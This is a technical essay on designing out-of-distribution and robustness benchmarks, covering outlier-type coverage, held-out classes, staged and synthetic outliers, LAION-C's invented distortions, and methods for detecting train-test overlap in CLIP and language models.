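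The table gives average ranks for three of the 14 methods, where 1 is best. TabPFN-OD predicts each feature from the others and measures the error. OutFormer is a foundation model for outlier detection, and EGMM combines many simple probability models.

| Outlier type | TabPFN-OD | OutFormer | EGMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace | 8.40 | 1.34 | 4.70 |
| Measurement | 3.26 | 4.35 | 2.96 |
| Structural | 3.10 | 6.76 | 3.40 |
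| Probabilistic | 1.39 | 1.88 | 2.79 |
| Dependence | 1.57 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Mean of all five | 3.54 | 3.37 | 3.27 |
| Mean without subspace | 2.33 | 3.88 | 2.91 |

Over all five types, the methods are nearly tied, with TabPFN-OD slightly behind. Without the subspace row, TabPFN-OD is clearly ahead. The rows differ in their simulated normal data as well as in outlier type. But measurement and structural outliers share the same kind of normal data, and OutFormer still worsens from 4.35 to 6.76 between them.

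An irrelevant row can mislead as well. Besides other foods and non-food, Krumpl and colleagues tested unrelated photographs from public collections and 25 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise and plain colours. This table gives the percentage of outliers that each detector missed when it was allowed to reject 1% of good items, averaged over four sorting tasks:

| Detector | Other foods | Non-food | Unrelated photographs | Synthetic |
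|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 54.6 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| ViM | 66.8 | 56.6 | 31.4 | 23.9 |
| ATS | 80.8 | 68.0 | 2.3 | 20.0 |
| MSP | 87.8 | 82.5 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

GRAM, which uses statistics of the activity inside a network, would look almost perfect without the first two columns. Its average is 23.5% over all four columns and 45.7% over the first two. A sorting machine will never photograph a landscape, so the 23.5% average is much too favorable for the claim about the almond line.

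### Holding out existing classes

The easiest way to fill the grid is to train on some classes of a labelled dataset and use the others as outliers. Splitting the data by any measurable property also works. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting movements in traffic, scores each scenario on a property and holds out those at the unusual end of the range. Because all the scenarios come from the same collection, their format and quality stay the same, and the chosen property is the main difference between the training data and the outliers.

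An early example for road scenes is the Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) benchmark, by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. They removed every training photograph that contained a motorcycle, bicycle or train, then tested whether detectors could find the pixels that belonged to those objects in 810 test photographs. Three reserved objects is very few, but CAOS also has a simulated test, with 250 different object models placed in virtual towns. The simulator drew each object with the right lighting and orientation. Earlier benchmarks used cut-out objects pasted into photographs, which a detector could find by their edges or wrong shadows.

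The choice of test affects the comparison. A detector based on dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary, had an AUROC of 0.908 on the reserved objects and only 0.699 on the inserted ones. Plain confidence had 0.877 on both. (The training scenes also differed, so the objects may not explain all of the gap.)

A more basic problem with held-out classes is that they may not be anomalous in any consistent sense. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) took image collections with ten classes and treated each class in turn as the anomaly and the other nine as normal, using detectors that had no class labels. On CIFAR-10, between 43% and 50% of the results had an AUROC below 0.5, and reversing the score would have pushed the others below 0.5 instead.

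Results fall below chance because nine varied classes cover a lot of ground. If the tenth lies in the middle of them, its images are closer to typical normal images than many normal images are. Ascárate and colleagues propose a simple check, called neighbourhood class leakage, that requires no training:

leakage = average over images of (share of the k nearest neighbours that belong to another class)

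Leakage is 0 if every class forms its own cluster, and about 0.9 if ten equal classes are mixed at random. It was about 0.24 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and between 0.76 and 0.84 for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. With raw pixels, 3% of the Fashion-MNIST results had an AUROC below 0.5, compared with 43% for each of the other two datasets.

The check isn't perfect, because when the detectors used compressed codes of the clothing pictures instead of pixels, the share of reversed results rose to 23% while leakage stayed about the same. All the detectors were also classical and worked on pixels or fairly simple codes. The features of a large pretrained network would probably separate the classes better, so a builder should measure leakage in the features that the tested detector uses.

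### Combining new categories with new styles

In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) deliberately made the held-out classes hard to detect. To build their benchmark, ImageNet-X, they divided ImageNet's thousand categories into 500 normal ones and 500 outliers, separating closely related categories wherever they could. For example, the Dalmatian is a normal category and the Great Pyrenees is an outlier. The test set has 25,000 normal images and 25,000 outlier images.

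ImageNet-FS-X adds covariate shift to both the in-distribution and the outlier sets, using newly collected photographs, artistic renditions and corrupted images. If only the outliers were drawings, a detector could succeed by flagging drawings, without recognising any unfamiliar category.

All nine detectors in the study use CLIP. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 on conventional far outliers and from 0.67 to 0.81 on ImageNet-X. The added styles lowered each detector's AUROC by another 0.04 to 0.07.

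The new styles barely changed the ranking of the methods, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X. The rank correlation between the conventional far outliers and ImageNet-X was only about 0.22, based on the published scores. Harder categories were therefore much more informative than new styles for choosing between these methods. The styles were still needed to estimate how well any of the methods would work.

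Neither benchmark predicts results in a different field very well. NegPrompt, which learns descriptions of what an image is not, was the best of the nine methods on both. But it was the worst, with an AUROC of 0.58, on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, where some animal species served as outliers.

### Staging and simulating outliers

In staged capture, the builder makes physical outliers and records them with the system's own sensor. For ICONIC-444, Krumpl and colleagues took 3.1 million images of items falling through a prototype sorting machine. The items belong to 444 classes, 387 of them food. They recorded one class at a time, cleaned the machine after each run, and photographed each object only once. They also drilled, painted or burned items to make 53 classes of damaged goods.

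Recording each class separately could let the lighting drift between sessions and reveal the class. To check for this, a network was trained on images with the almonds hidden behind a uniform blue. It classified 18.8% correctly among seven almond classes, compared with about 95.6% for a network shown the almonds, so the background contained almost no useful information.

Staged images can also be unfamiliar to models trained on the web. CLIP classified only 34.7% of almond images correctly, even after Krumpl and colleagues had tuned its text prompts. A standard CLIP detector had an AUROC of 0.44 on other foods. It did worst on the supposedly easy synthetic images, where its AUROC of 0.10 meant that it usually rated noise and plain colours as more normal than almonds.

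Simulating outliers takes less work than collecting real ones and gives exact control over the cause of each outlier, but a simulated outlier may resemble a model's training data. Ding and colleagues think this is why TabPFN-OD did so well on four of their five types, since its underlying model had trained on data with similarly varied relations between features. They also collected real outliers by selecting tables with a label such as "fraud", "failure" or "defect" from half of a collection of 627 million. Automatic filtering left 2,907 candidates, but only 1,300 were really about anomalies, and removing duplicates left 790.

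One of their filters kept a table only if a classifier trained with the labels could separate the anomalies with an AUROC of at least 0.6. This removes tables where detection is hopeless, but it may also remove real failures that are very hard to spot. For images, LAION-C fills the distortion row with newly invented distortions.

### How many types are enough

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all the relevant types. If a builder draws one type at random, the model passes with probability 1 − p. It passes k such types in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

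(1 − p)^k = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Types drawn, all passed | Upper bound on the share of types failed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A detector that found all three reserved objects in the road photographs could still fail on most other objects. When a detector is tested on a larger number of types, k, and fails on none, 3/k is a good approximation of the upper bound on its failure rate. One failure among 30 types raises that bound from 10% to about 15%.

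Testers need to define "passing" before the test begins, for example as catching 95% of an outlier type while flagging at most 1% of normal inputs. Each type then needs enough images to measure its catch rate. With 500 images per type, as in most of ICONIC-444's outlier sets, a measured catch rate of 95% is accurate to within about two percentage points.

Adding more outlier types is a better use of the budget than adding more images. Suppose catch rates average 50% and vary between types with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 10,000 images split over 10 types, the average catch rate has a standard error of 9.5 points. Splitting the same 10,000 images over 100 types reduces the standard error to 3 points.

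The bound also applies only to the whole pool. If thirty types are divided equally among the five rows of the grid, each row has six, and a model that passes all six has a bound of 39% for that row. To make a claim about sensor faults in particular, a builder needs to include many kinds of sensor fault.

### When the types are not a random sample

Outlier types can be drawn at random only from a list, and usually no such list exists. Mukhoti and colleagues note that there are infinitely many possible outliers and that researchers choose their test sets fairly arbitrarily. In practice, benchmark builders use the types they can obtain. Krumpl and colleagues needed classes that were available in bulk. This requirement is sensible for a dataset of that size, but it excludes rare outliers, such as a strange object that falls into a sorting machine once a year.

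Types are often related. Black, white, red, green and blue images count as five of ICONIC-444's 25 synthetic types, and a detector that recognises one of them will probably recognise the rest. If 30 types form 10 families of three, and the types in each family always pass or fail together, the bound rises from 10% to 26%. Counting datasets has the same problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025) brings together 29 OOD datasets because earlier work covered too few kinds of shift, but several of them consist of different photographs with similar corruptions.

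Even a true random sample of outlier types would give every type equal weight. A model that fails on 2% of types may be useless if those types are common, or dangerous if they include glass.

Varied outlier types are useful even if they were not drawn at random. One type that a detector clearly misses is enough to refute the claim that it catches every kind of foreign object, however the builder found that type, and a more varied test is more likely to include such a type. Variety also makes it harder for a method to win merely because it suits one kind of outlier, as the nearest-neighbour methods apparently did on ADBench.

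How much a new outlier type adds to a benchmark depends on how it differs from the existing types. Mukhoti and colleagues found that models that did well on their generated outliers also tended to do well on the usual tests, so those outliers made the test harder without changing the models' ranking much. A benchmark builder with room for one more type should therefore prefer a kind of outlier the benchmark lacks to another variant of one it already covers well.

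For a narrow use, a builder can also actually draw the outlier types at random. The owner of the almond line could list every foreign object found in ten years of rejects, complaints and inspection reports, group the near-duplicates, and draw 30 groups at random. If the detector passes all 30, the 10% bound holds for that list. The bound doesn't cover objects that have never turned up before, so the builder would have to choose those by judgement and report them separately.

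## Finding out whether the model has already seen the test

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. It correctly classified 63% of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 77% for ResNet-101, a network trained only on ImageNet. But on ImageNet-Sketch, about 50,000 drawings of the same categories, CLIP got 49% and ResNet-101 got 28%.

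CLIP may lead on drawings because it has learned what dogs and teapots look like well enough to recognise them in any medium. Its lead may instead come from training overlap, if LAION contains so many drawings that they are in-distribution for CLIP. The score would be the same in both cases. A model that scores 70% might do equally well on familiar and unfamiliar items, or it might get 95% on the half of the test that resembles its training data and 45% on the rest. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to classify drawings, but an OOD benchmark is supposed to predict results on inputs the model hasn't seen, where the two models would be 25 points apart.

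Detection scores are just as ambiguous, and on older tests they are approaching the maximum. In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024) used DINOv2 as a detector without further training, measuring how far an image's features were from the average of each known class. On an established benchmark, with ImageNet as the normal data and unrelated collections as outliers, its average AUROC was 0.925. Their benchmark, OODDB, takes normal images and outliers from the same collection, so that, for example, unfamiliar car models appear among familiar ones. The same detector had an AUROC of 0.790 on OODDB, and 0.722 when the reference images came in different visual styles from the test images.

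The older test leaves little room for comparing strong models. OODDB is harder because its outliers are closer to the in-distribution data. Its images also come from public collections, so DINOv2's lower scores aren't evidence that it was never trained on similar images.

### Searching open training data

If the training data are public, the easiest check is a keyword search of the captions or text. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found images with similar distortions, though these were not necessarily copies of test images. Finding none would have been much weaker evidence that LAION lacked such images, since people rarely mention distortions like motion blur in captions.

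The number of matches is also informative. *No Zero-Shot Without Exponential Data*, a study of 34 models and five training collections, found that accuracy rises linearly only as the amount of relevant data rises exponentially. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a concept would therefore help about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The trend held even after the researchers controlled for similarity between individual training and test items, so a concept can be familiar to a model even if no training item closely matches a test item.

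Near-duplicate search looks for copies of individual test items, allowing for small changes such as a crop. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near duplicates of 1,553 ImageNet-Sketch drawings (3.1%) in LAION-400M, compared with 18 in ImageNet's training set. For the 30,000 paintings, toys and other renditions in ImageNet-R, they found 297. Even if CLIP got every copied drawing right and would otherwise have got them all wrong, the copies would add only 3.1 points to its ImageNet-Sketch score, which is 22 points higher than ResNet-101's.

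A common method for text takes every run of 13 consecutive words or word pieces in a test item and counts how many of these runs occur in the training data. This finds copies but misses rewritten versions. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 contains a function that does the same job by a different method and shares almost no wording with the exercise.

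They call such items semantic duplicates. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's initial training data and all of the data for its later stages, and found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. They then tested filters that several developers have described on these pairs of problems and duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

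The figure for MBPP is less alarming than it looks, because a training item counts as a duplicate if it poses the same task or a more general one, and MBPP's exercises are so basic that any large collection of Python code would probably contain them. But the search also found exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, in data for one of the later training stages. Olmo's developers have since fixed this. A looser search also accepts similar words. *SoftMatcha 2 (2026)*, a tool that runs such searches on very large text collections, lists 36 benchmark problems that the looser search flagged and exact search did not.

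To find semantic duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues used nearest neighbours in a feature space, which also works for images. A network g turns every item into a list of numbers, and the similarity of a test item t to the training data is that of its closest match:

s(t) = maximum over training items x of cos(g(t), g(x))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point the same way. For text, a high value justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that two items are duplicates. Even at similarities above 0.8, fewer than 85% of the pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues examined were duplicates, so they had a language model judge each pair. Measured against the researchers' own labels, the language model missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was part of the other.

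For images, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP classified 35% of drawings correctly when the closest LAION image was distantly similar (0.38), and up to 69% when it was nearly identical. This correlation doesn't show how much the matches themselves contribute to the score, because common objects are probably both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close match.

Any search that starts from individual test items can also fail to show that the model has already seen their style. For example, a drawing of a cat is not a near neighbour of a drawing of a dog, but training on the cat drawing may still teach a model a good deal about drawings.

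### Retraining CLIP without similar images

Removing similar images and retraining the model directly measures their effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues first removed redundant images from LAION, which left 199.8 million and hardly changed CLIP's accuracy. They then added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar. This left the test drawings no more similar to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet's.

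They did this separately for six tests and once for all six together. The table gives the resulting accuracies in per cent:

| Images removed from training | Number removed | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| Too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| Too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
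| Too similar to any of the six tests | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

Removing the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch from CLIP's training data lowered its score on that test by 5.4 points, to 44.78%. Networks trained on ImageNet that do as well as CLIP on photographs would be expected to get only about 14% of the drawings right. Close matches therefore explain roughly 15% of the 36-point gap between that expected score and CLIP's original score.

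Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP had mainly used the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise. The experiment rules out close matches as the main cause, as far as the similarity measure can be trusted (it comes from another CLIP model). But it left many drawings in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure removed very similar sketches but kept most sketches of other animals and objects.

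They pointed this out themselves, and doubted that anyone could fairly remove a whole style. For example, it is unclear whether a filter for sketches should remove photographs of tattoos, or of objects with a small sketch on them.

### Retraining CLIP on photographs alone

A year later, several of the same researchers tried it in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, counting an image as natural if it kept fine textures, as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, and as ambiguous if it mixed the two or fitted neither. They then trained classifiers on these labels and made them strict enough that, on a validation set, 98% of the images accepted as natural, and 98% of those accepted as renditions, were correctly labelled.

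The classifiers identified 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions among the 200 million LAION images, and the researchers set the rest aside. The same classifiers also found renditions that the earlier experiment had missed. After the removal of images similar to any of the six tests, renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the training set, or more than 11 million images, compared with at least 7.9% before.

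They then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the tests, some of which had photographs among the renditions. These are the average accuracies in per cent, over five tests of natural images and seven of renditions:

| Training set | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| Natural images only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
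| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on natural images. The rows with replacements are the best evidence in either study because they rule out the possibility that the filter simply made the training set worse. Putting renditions back restored all of the lost accuracy. The comparison with random LAION samples also gave similar results at every size from 4 million to 57 million images, which makes it less likely that a larger collection of photographs would close the gap.

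Together, the experiments suggest that CLIP can recognise a drawing of a dog without having trained on a similar one, provided it has trained on many drawings of other things. This is real generalisation, but to new drawings in a familiar style, so ImageNet-Sketch is a poor test of how a model trained on LAION would perform on an unfamiliar style.

Training overlap doesn't fully explain accuracy on renditions, because the model trained on natural images still got 17.81% of them right. Some of that may come from renditions the filter missed. Its precision was 98% on the validation set and 95% on a further test set, so between one and three million of the 57 million images may not have been natural. But the researchers found that models with more natural images in training needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy, so training on natural images does seem to help with renditions.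 They expect similar results for other kinds of shift, though they tested only this one.

### Adding overlap to language models

Spiesberger and colleagues did the opposite and added overlap. They chose MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning problems in story form, because they had found no duplicates of it in their search. They trained three language models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of those replaced by reworked versions of half the MuSR problems. Accuracy on the other half, which had no duplicates in the new data, was 10 to 11 points higher than after the ordinary training. Deleting the overlapping items from a test therefore isn't enough to remove the effect of overlap.

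For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model with ordinary training got worse between the fifth and tenth pass through the data. The amount of duplication was based on how often duplicates of MBPP's exercises occur, so it was realistic mainly for easy tests. In a separate experiment, training on texts that were merely close to MuSR in feature space barely changed accuracy, so similarity of topic wasn't the cause.

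### When the training data are secret

Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, let alone retrain them. The simplest precaution is to use test items created after the model's training cutoff, but these can still resemble the training data. A new photograph may share its style with photographs the model was trained on, and a new problem may be a reworded version of an older one.

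A membership test is an attempt to infer from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data, usually from how predictable the model finds the item. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 such tests on OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family. They matched the training texts and the unseen texts for wording, and for quality and date where they could. The best tests had an average AUROC of only 0.68. One of these, also among the simplest, compares how predictable a text is with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a much more compute-intensive method that trains extra models for comparison, but its AUROC also stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

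Membership tests can look better than this if the seen and unseen texts are badly matched. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched them, AUROCs moved by up to 0.42. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models (2024)* explains that if all the unseen texts are from after the cutoff, anyone can separate them from the training texts by looking for signs of their date, without using the model. For images, *FiMMIA (2025)* recommends checking whether a small classifier with simple image features can separate the seen images from the unseen ones. If it can, a membership test's success may not depend on the model's memory.

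Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*. Showing that a membership test rarely gives false positives requires knowing how the same model would behave if it had not trained on the item. They argue that this is impossible for a large closed model, because nobody outside the company can retrain it. They accept long verbatim reproduction as evidence, since a model is unlikely to produce such text by chance.

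They also recommend planting random markers. A test builder could, for example, draw one number at random from a list of 1,000 and publish it with the test. If a model later assigns that number a higher probability than any of the other 999, the builder can conclude that the model has seen the test, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false accusation. The builder has to add the marker before release, and it detects only exposure to the test itself, not familiarity with the test's style.

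Weak evidence about single items can add up over a whole benchmark. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate how many items an audit needs for an 80% chance of detecting overlap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

n ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²

Here α is the share of the benchmark that the model trained on, and e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.68 corresponds to an e of about 0.66. The audit then needs about 1,400 items if the model trained on 10% of the benchmark, and about 140,000 if it trained on 1%. Few benchmarks are that large, so when an audit finds no evidence of overlap, it was often too small to detect any.

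Even these numbers are only a rough guide. The formula requires matched examples of seen and unseen items. When Shihab and colleagues tried it at the small sample sizes it prescribed, it failed in all nine cases that had passed their validity checks. They also cite a study by Zarzecki and colleagues of 25 models, in which only 201 of 335 audits were correct.

Developers know more than outsiders about whether test items were in the training data, but their statements are more useful when they admit overlap than when they deny it. A developer that says it removed test items has usually removed only copies, and Spiesberger and colleagues' results show how much overlap that leaves. OpenAI has admitted overlap for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, it reports that every leading model it tested could reproduce the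 original fix or verbatim details of the problem for some tasks.

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models may have become much better at programming, but the tasks come from public code, so models may also have seen that code in training. The same two explanations are possible for CLIP's score on drawings.

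### Comparing familiar and unfamiliar items

The remaining option is to compare a model's results on the published test with its results on new items of the same kind. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried this on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They altered each image so that the correct answer changed, for instance by changing the number on a speed-limit sign. They then deliberately trained two models on the published questions and compared them with the same models before that training.

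On MMStar, one of the two tests, a clean version of Qwen2-VL got 62.0% of the published questions right and 78.2% of the altered ones. One version trained for three passes on the published questions got 99.0% of those right and 56.0% of the altered ones. Every model trained on the test did worse on the altered questions than on the published ones, while both clean models did better on the altered questions.

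The method works well here because the altered questions were no harder than the published ones, as the clean models' results confirm. The altered questions were in fact much easier, and the other clean model, LLaVA, gained 31.5 points on them. A model trained on only a few of the published questions might therefore still do better on the altered ones and pass as clean.

A closed model may have no clean version to compare with, which makes a drop in its score on new items easy to misread. A low score on the new items doesn't prove that they are unfamiliar, because they could simply be harder or have wrong labels. Using that score to conclude that overlap raised the score on the old items is therefore circular. Anyone who builds a benchmark from the inputs that existing models get wrong risks making the same mistake. Li and colleagues count difficulty as evidence that LAION-C's distortions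 are new, but they add two checks that don't depend on the models' accuracy.

For a closed model, the best independent evidence of what it was trained on may come from a public dataset such as LAION. If a distortion or style is common in LAION, it is very probably also in any large private collection of web images. Its absence from LAION is weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because a private collection may be larger and may include images the developer made or bought.

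## Inventing image distortions that the web does not contain

The web already contains blurred, noisy and foggy photographs, so a benchmark builder who wants unfamiliar distortions may have to invent them. Li and colleagues did this for LAION-C, a robustness benchmark meant to replace ImageNet-C for models trained on web data. They wanted distortions so artificial that similar pictures would be rare online, and accepted that no camera would produce them.

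They began with a larger pool of candidates. Early trials showed that current models handled the simpler ones well, so they settled on six that were harder, seemed rare on the web and called for an ability that helps in recognising objects:

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Weakest to strongest setting | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar average colour | Tile size 4 to 28 | Seeing the whole instead of the parts |
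| Stickers | Pastes small patches of other photographs at random places | 100 to 1,200 patches | Seeing the whole instead of the parts |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 to 20 regions | Managing without texture |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture in short strokes of the local average colour | 224 to 60 columns of strokes | Managing without texture |
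| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes | Mentally completing a partly hidden object |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid | Brightness changes of 50 to as much as 255 | Adapting to local lighting |

Each distortion has five levels of intensity, from one that barely affects accuracy to one that reduces it to chance. Li and colleagues set the strongest level so that either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized network, would do no better than chance, which is 6.25% with 16 classes. This range should let the benchmark separate weak models from strong ones and leave room for future models to improve. But when the benchmark appeared, ViT-H, a larger network trained on two billion LAION images, already scored 47.1% on the strongest level of Glitched and 56.6% on the strongest level of Luminance Checkerboard.

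The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. People can't sort pictures into a thousand categories in a laboratory session, so Li and colleagues merged some of ImageNet's categories into 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat, chair, snake and tool. They removed by hand any photograph that fitted two classes, such as a dog with a ball, and kept 273 per class. That makes 4,368 photographs, and six distortions at five intensities turn them into 131,040 test images. (The number of outlier types is still only six.)

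### Evidence that the distortions are new

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to a model trained on LAION. One is that LAION contains pictures with ImageNet-C's distortions, but this does not show whether it also contains LAION-C's.

The web probably contains images similar to at least two of the six distortions. Photomosaics, large pictures made from many small ones, are a familiar genre of digital art, and people also make glitched images for fun. A public program for making such images inspired the code for Glitched. According to Li and colleagues, LAION-C's version is more extreme than earlier ones, but a model could still have learned something useful from milder examples.

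Strong models' scores level off on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes as LAION-C, but on LAION-C their scores are lower and more spread out. The LAION-C paper also argues that if the same models do much worse on one test than another, the harder test is probably further from their training data.

However, a distortion that models find hard isn't necessarily new to them. No model can identify the object in a completely blacked-out photograph, yet plain black images are common on the web. LAION-C has a milder form of this problem, because Stickers and Geometric Shapes hide more than 60% of the object at the weakest level and more than 90% at the strongest. The difficulty also comes partly from how Li and colleagues chose the distortions. They passed over candidates that current models handled well, then set the top intensity so that a network or a person would fail, which would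 make the test hard even if every distortion in it were common online.

The remaining argument uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images by the averages and spreads of their features:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is a collection's average feature vector, Σ is the matrix of how its features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With features from a CLIP model, the distance to LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Both benchmarks distort ImageNet photographs, so most of the difference probably comes from the distortions. The typical LAION-C image seems less like the typical LAION image than the typical ImageNet-C image is.

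But a collection can be far from LAION by this measure even if LAION is full of similar images. With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose LAION's images have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 on that feature, and a test set has an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. The FID is 8² + 9² = 145, which is large compared with LAION's variance of 10² = 100. Yet if LAION's values follow a normal distribution, about 12% of its images (some 46 million in a collection of 400 million) lie between 6 and 10, where nearly all the test images are.

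So LAION-C is probably less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on LAION, though it may not be new to them. Searching LAION for the nearest neighbours of the distorted images themselves would test this more directly. The training data of models built after LAION-C's release may also include its images and code, which are now on the web.

### Telling unfamiliar images from impossible ones

To check that the distortions had left enough information to answer, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on more than 336,000 photographs from ImageNet's training set, altered with the benchmark's own distortions. They then tested it on the benchmark again. The photographs in the test were still new to the network, but the distortions no longer were. These are its accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five intensities:

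| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Most of the images are solvable. On the strongest level of Vertical Lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the strokes kept enough information to identify nearly every object, but the untuned network could not use it. On the strongest level of Mosaic, accuracy reached only 47.7%. Some of those images may be impossible to identify, or the network may have needed more training.

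The Stickers result is less certain than it looks. The same paper also reports accuracy at each intensity, and for Stickers these figures average about 45% before fine-tuning and 61% after. That is a gain of 16 points, compared with 43 in the paper's other figures. For Geometric Shapes, the two scores before fine-tuning differ even more, at 64.4% and about 12%. Both tests are worth rerunning before anyone relies on these distortions, and the public code makes that fairly easy.

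Improvement from fine-tuning is also better evidence that a distortion is novel than difficulty is. Accuracy on blacked-out photographs would stay at chance however long the network trained on them, whereas accuracy on an unfamiliar but readable distortion should improve a lot. By that standard, Vertical Lines was very unfamiliar to ViT-H and Luminance Checkerboard was not much of an obstacle. This evidence is only suggestive, since fine-tuning also helps with familiar distortions. Fine-tuning the same network on ImageNet-C's distortions would show how much improvement to expect from the extra training alone.

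The fine-tuned network has trained on these distortions, so its scores no longer measure OOD performance. Its 93.6% on Vertical Lines measures how well it learned that distortion, and it might do no better than before on a new one. Li and colleagues therefore ask researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis. They also suspect that the fine-tuned network relies on features that a person wouldn't use.

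They call the tuned accuracies an upper bound that no normal model can be expected to reach. That is too strong, because fine-tuning one network shows only that accuracy can be at least this high. In their own comparison, an OpenAI CLIP model that had not trained on the distortions got 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard, slightly more than the fine-tuned ViT-H.

### People and models on the same images

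Li and colleagues also tested 19 students in a dark booth, with 11,400 trials in all. Each student looked at a distorted image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. A warm-up used other distortions, so that nobody could practise on the real ones, and a small bonus rewarded high accuracy. The table compares the students with the best network listed for each distortion and with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 (accuracy in per cent):

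| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |

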